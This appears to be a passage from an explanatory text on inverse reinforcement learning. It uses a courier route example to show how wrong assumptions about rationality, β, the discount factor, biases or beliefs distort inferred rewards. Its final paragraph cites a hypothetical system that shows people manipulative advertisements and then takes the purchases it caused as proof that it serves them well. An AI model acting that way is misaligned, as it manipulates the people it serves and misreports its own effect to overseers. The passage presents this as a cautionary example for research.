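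The reward that minimises ε is also a poor estimate, because it is the one that makes the expert look best. Suppose the courier takes A on 89 trips, B on 10 and C on one. The smallest ε is about 0.027, at $t = 1/3$, where A and B are equally good and only the trip on C counts as a mistake. If $t$ is really 0.25, the gap is 0.078. A designer should therefore use the minimum ε to test the assumption, then allow a larger ε when inferring the reward.

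When a designer has stated a bound on an expert's loss, an empty feasible set shows that something is wrong, but a small error can leave the set non-empty. The courier who takes C loses 2.75 per trip when $t = 0.25$. If the designer claims a bound of 2.6, no weights fit, so the check detects the error. If the designer claims 2.7, every $t$ from 0.30 to 0.34 fits, so the check passes even though the learner has excluded the true value of $t$.

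### Predicting the expert somewhere else

A reward that predicts new trips on the same streets, such as the logarithm of the expert's policy described earlier, may still fail elsewhere. Inferring the reward in some environments and predicting the expert's behaviour in another is a more informative test.

Suppose roadworks lengthen route B from 6 minutes to 14, so that it is slower and muddier than A. A courier who took B to save time will switch to A, but one who took it out of habit will keep taking it, and the learner's prediction will fail.

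This test would miss a courier who wrongly believes that B has 1 unit of mud instead of 2. With $t = 0.25$, this courier thinks B costs 2.25 and A costs 2.5, so it takes B. After the roadworks it switches to A, just as a courier who cared more about time would. To tell them apart, the learner needs to observe a choice where the courier knows how much mud there is. If a familiar lane saves 2.5 minutes and crosses 1 unit of mud, a courier with $t = 0.25$ will avoid it, while one with $t \ge 1/3$ will use it.

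Economists have run strong tests of this kind on people. Rawat and Rust describe two studies, from 2006 and 2026, in which researchers fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and used it to predict how the treatment group would change its behaviour. Both predictions were accurate, which is much better evidence for the inferred preferences than a good fit to the control group, but only for changes similar to the treatment.

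Performance alone is weaker evidence. Rawat and Rust also describe a 2021 comparison in which programs trained to minimise lap time matched the speed of human racing drivers but controlled the car quite differently. So a driver can be close to optimal for lap time even though minimising lap time doesn't explain how they drive.

### How much the learner's choice depends on ε and β

Since the data rarely determine ε or β, the designer should vary them and see whether the learner's decision changes. In the earlier flood, route A closes and the courier can take B or a diversion of 9 minutes with 1 unit of mud. If the courier always took A before the flood, the diversion's worst-case regret is $(1 + 2\varepsilon)/3$ and B's is 1. The diversion is the safer choice for any ε below 1, so the designer doesn't need to know ε precisely.

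The choice is more sensitive to β. For the courier who took A nine times for every B, the learner switches from the diversion to B when the assumed β passes about 4.4. If it assumes β = 8 when β is really 2, it takes B and loses 0.4 per trip. If it assumes β = 2 when β is really 8, it takes the diversion and loses 0.15. A designer who doesn't know which value is right could reasonably choose the diversion, because the loss is smaller if that choice is wrong.

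Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner using the Boltzmann model can assume any positive β and still rank all policies correctly. This seems to contradict the result above, but their theorem allows rewards of any size. A learner that assumes half the true β therefore infers a reward twice as large, which ranks the policies in the same order.

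If the designer has fixed the reward's scale, the reward can't grow to make up for the wrong β, so the error changes the weights instead. The table shows both cases for a courier with $t = 0.25$ and $\beta = 4$, who takes A about 7.4 times as often as B. With a fixed scale, the learner matches that ratio.

| Assumed β | Weights on time and mud, free scale | A unit of mud is as bad as | $t$ when $t + m = 1$ | A unit of mud is as bad as |
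|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 3 minutes | 0.17 | 5 minutes |
| 4 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 3 minutes | 0.25 | 3 minutes |
| 8 | 0.125 and 0.375 | 3 minutes | 0.29 | 2.4 minutes |

A learner with a fixed scale and $\beta = 2$ would accept a four-minute detour to avoid one unit of mud, which leaves the courier 0.25 worse off each time. Leaving the scale free avoids this error but requires far more data. The learner must then find two weights, so it also needs an estimate of how often the courier takes C, and the courier almost never does. Even with a free scale, a wrong $\beta$ matters if the learner must weigh the inferred reward against something with a known value, such as a toll.

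### Which errors leave the reward usable

Skalse and Abate's theorem about β is part of a wider study of what happens when the assumed behavioural model is wrong. They suppose that the learner has unlimited data and ask whether the inferred reward is still equivalent to the true one. One standard of equivalence is that both rewards have the same optimal policies. A stricter standard is that they rank all policies the same way. With no restrictions on the reward, the three usual models tolerate these errors:

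| Assumed model | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | No errors | Not guaranteed even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann | Any expert who sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Wrong weight on entropy |

The Boltzmann model's tolerance is useful but limited. Suppose a courier takes A on 60% of trips, C on 35% and B on 5%, and the learner gives each route its own reward instead of calculating it from minutes and mud. If A is the best route and B the second best, the learner will identify A correctly but rank C above B, so it will choose badly if A floods. The guarantee doesn't cover the courier who takes B out of habit, because that courier's most frequent action isn't the best one.

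None of the three models is robust to an error in the dynamics or the discount factor. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error in the learned reward on a scale from 0, where the learned and true rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. It shows that however small the mistake in the dynamics or the discount factor, the error in the reward isn't guaranteed to be below 0.5. In 2022 Skalse and Abate had expected that a nearly correct discount factor would still give a nearly correct reward.

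Potential shaping explains the result for the discount factor. Suppose the expert uses 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.89. In the learner's model, adding $0.89\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward changes no decisions, so the inferred reward may include it. Under the expert's real discount factor, this term no longer cancels completely and leaves $-0.01\,\Phi(s')$ on each move. If a bridge has a potential of 1,000, the remainder is a hidden penalty of 10 for riding onto it.

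Such a large potential requires equally large rewards. If rewards have to lie between −1 and 1, the bridge's potential can't be much above 1, because the agent loses that much reward when it leaves the bridge. The hidden penalty is then about 0.01, which matters only if the expert's real preferences are just as weak. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward.

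They also prove that a tiny change in the expert's policy can correspond to a complete reversal of the reward, which happens when the expert is nearly indifferent between the options. Suppose the courier's costs are a thousandth of their usual size and only A and B are open. With $\beta = 4$, the courier takes A on 50.05% of trips, and a courier with the opposite preferences takes it on 49.95%. At the usual costs, the estimate is much less sensitive to small changes in behavior. If the courier's share of trips by B rises from 12% to 14%, the estimate of $t$ moves only from 0.250 to 0.258. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for all experts, but it doesn't show that inference usually fails.

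A mistake about the expert's options can do more damage. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 study that found the effects can be catastrophic. Suppose the learner thinks the courier could use a clean six-minute short cut, but it is actually private. By taking A, the courier seems to waste four minutes for nothing, and the only weight that fits is $t = 0$. The smallest ε is zero, so the check passes, and the learner concludes that the courier doesn't mind delay.

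Skalse and Abate recommend examining inferred rewards before using them, combining demonstrations with other kinds of data, and planning in ways that account for the possibility that the reward is wrong.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

More thorough checks of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any reward, some planner produces the observed policy. They also argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help. If the learner has the true explanation, written as a program containing the expert's planner and reward, a few extra lines can run the planner on the reward to get the policy, then build a new planner that outputs this policy whatever the reward is. The new planner predicts exactly the same behaviour when paired with a reward of zero.

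In any reasonable programming language, those extra lines add only a small fixed length, so the true explanation can never be much shorter than this worthless one. It is probably longer, because it has to identify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full explanation of their behaviour would have to include such details.

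Other measures of simplicity don't help. Counting a program's running time still leaves a worthless explanation among the simplest. Limiting the complexity of the reward doesn't rule out a reward of zero, which is as simple as possible, and limiting the complexity of the planner doesn't rule out the greedy expert described earlier, which needs only a very simple planner. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex fails too, because an explanation can meet that requirement by using one of these two explanations in some states and the other in the rest.

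The argument is convincing when a learner starts with only behaviour and a bias towards simplicity, but it is less of a problem for a designer who is willing to make assumptions about people. Assuming that the courier usually prefers less delay and less mud, and usually acts on this, rules out both the reward of zero and the reversed reward. The designer still needs more specific assumptions or other evidence to deal with the courier's systematic errors.

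One source of evidence is how the expert reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and stays in against Bob. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that he holds the better hand. These rewards are exact opposites, and both explain her choice.

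If Alice were a program, an observer could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but only if the observer knew what the program's variables stood for. For a person, the observer would have to know what the activity in her brain stood for.

### Modelling the expert's biases

Researchers have also built specific biases into the behavioural model. Most IRL methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but a large body of research suggests that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic. A hyperbolic discounter might value a reward $R$ that is $d$ steps away at $R/(1+d)$. Suppose a courier can stop at a café for a reward of 10 or ride on for two more steps to earn 15. Four steps before the café, stopping there is worth 2 and riding on is worth 2.14, so the courier plans to ride on. At the café, the values are 10 and 5, so the courier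 stops.

Someone with a constant discount rate would never reverse their preference between the two, so a learner that assumes a constant rate has to treat either the plan or the stop as a mistake. Skalse and Abate list a 2016 study that infers rewards from people who discount roughly hyperbolically, and a 2018 study that does the same for risk-averse and risk-seeking people.

Learning the bias from data would avoid having to specify it in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this by learning the behavioural model and the reward in two separate steps. According to Skalse and Abate, they concluded that the approach has significant practical difficulties. Separating the steps gets around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem only by using information besides behaviour. If the learner is given the expert's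 reward on some tasks, it can infer how the expert errs there and allow for the same errors on other tasks, provided the expert makes the same kind of mistake on both.

A known bias can even make the expert's goals easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give an example with two goals of unequal value and a dangerous hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever goal is worth more, so the move doesn't show which goal is better. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the better goal. If a learner starts with even odds on the two goals and correctly models the person as optimistic, it can then identify the better goal with certainty.

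The learner can benefit from the optimism only if its behavioural model includes it. Chan and colleagues simulated many biases from the psychological literature, and Skalse and Abate report that the wrong behavioural model could cause large errors in the inferred reward. The errors shrank as the model became more accurate. This is more encouraging than the theoretical worst case, in which even a tiny inaccuracy can ruin the inference.

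Simulated experts may still make the problem look easier than it is. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study that found differences between recordings of people and data generated by the standard models. In the house-building experiments described earlier, for example, simulated reward maximisers built far faster than real people.

### When the expert is wrong about the world

An expert can plan well and still choose badly because it has a false belief about the dynamics. The near-optimality assumption leaves this out, because it measures how far the expert falls short of optimal under the real dynamics, not the ones it believes in. In their August 2026 survey of inferring preferences and beliefs, Rawat and Rust use the term "rational expectations" for the assumption that the believed and real dynamics are the same. They point out that methods that learn from recorded transitions without modelling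 the dynamics make this assumption implicitly.

Dropping the assumption adds many unknowns. With 100 states and four actions, the expert's policy has 300 free numbers, while its beliefs about the dynamics involve 40,000 transition probabilities. No amount of behaviour in one environment can determine both the beliefs and the reward without further restrictions.

In the courier example, let $x$ be the amount of mud that the courier expects on route B. The courier prefers B to A when

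$$6t + x(1-t) \le 10t, \quad \text{or} \quad x \le \frac{4t}{1-t}$$

A courier with $t = 0.25$ takes B if it expects at most $4/3$ units of mud, and one with $t = 0.1$ takes B if it expects at most 0.44. Unless the learner knows something about $x$, seeing the courier take B rules out at most $t = 0$, which still fits if the courier expects no mud.

The learner can make progress if it knows the reward from another source. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players that treats the server's reward as 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. The researchers also restricted the form that beliefs could take, so they could infer what servers believed about how serve direction affects their chance of winning. They concluded that distorted beliefs led the players to serve suboptimally. Rawat and Rust also cite laboratory experiments in which people made poor choices because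 their beliefs departed from Bayes' rule.

If the learner has no known reward to start from, it can try to correct the demonstrator's belief. For example, it could show the courier who expects 1 unit of mud on B an accurate map. If the courier then switches to A, its earlier choice was probably due to a false belief. If it stays on B, it may be acting out of habit or may mind mud less. Asking the courier how muddy it thinks B is would be easier, provided the answer is accurate.

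Rawat and Rust also describe a 2020 study of YouTube comments that allows for people who haven't gathered all the available information. In its model, people weigh the cost of paying attention against the benefit of choosing better. The method tests whether any reward and attention cost could explain the choices, and estimates both if so. Rawat and Rust say relatively little work has examined whether people choose badly because they can't optimise or because they have false beliefs.

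Ignoring an expert's false belief can make the learner do worse than the expert. The courier with $t = 0.25$ who underestimates the mud on B loses 0.5 per trip. A learner that assumes the courier is exactly optimal and has correct beliefs infers that $t$ is at least $1/3$, with an average of $2/3$. Using that average on another trip, the learner would ride through three units of mud to save two minutes, which leaves the courier worse off by 1.75.

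Wrongly assuming that the expert is near-optimal is more dangerous when the learner can influence what the expert believes. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they like the products. If the system treats every purchase as near-optimal, it will count the purchases its manipulation caused as evidence that it is serving people well.
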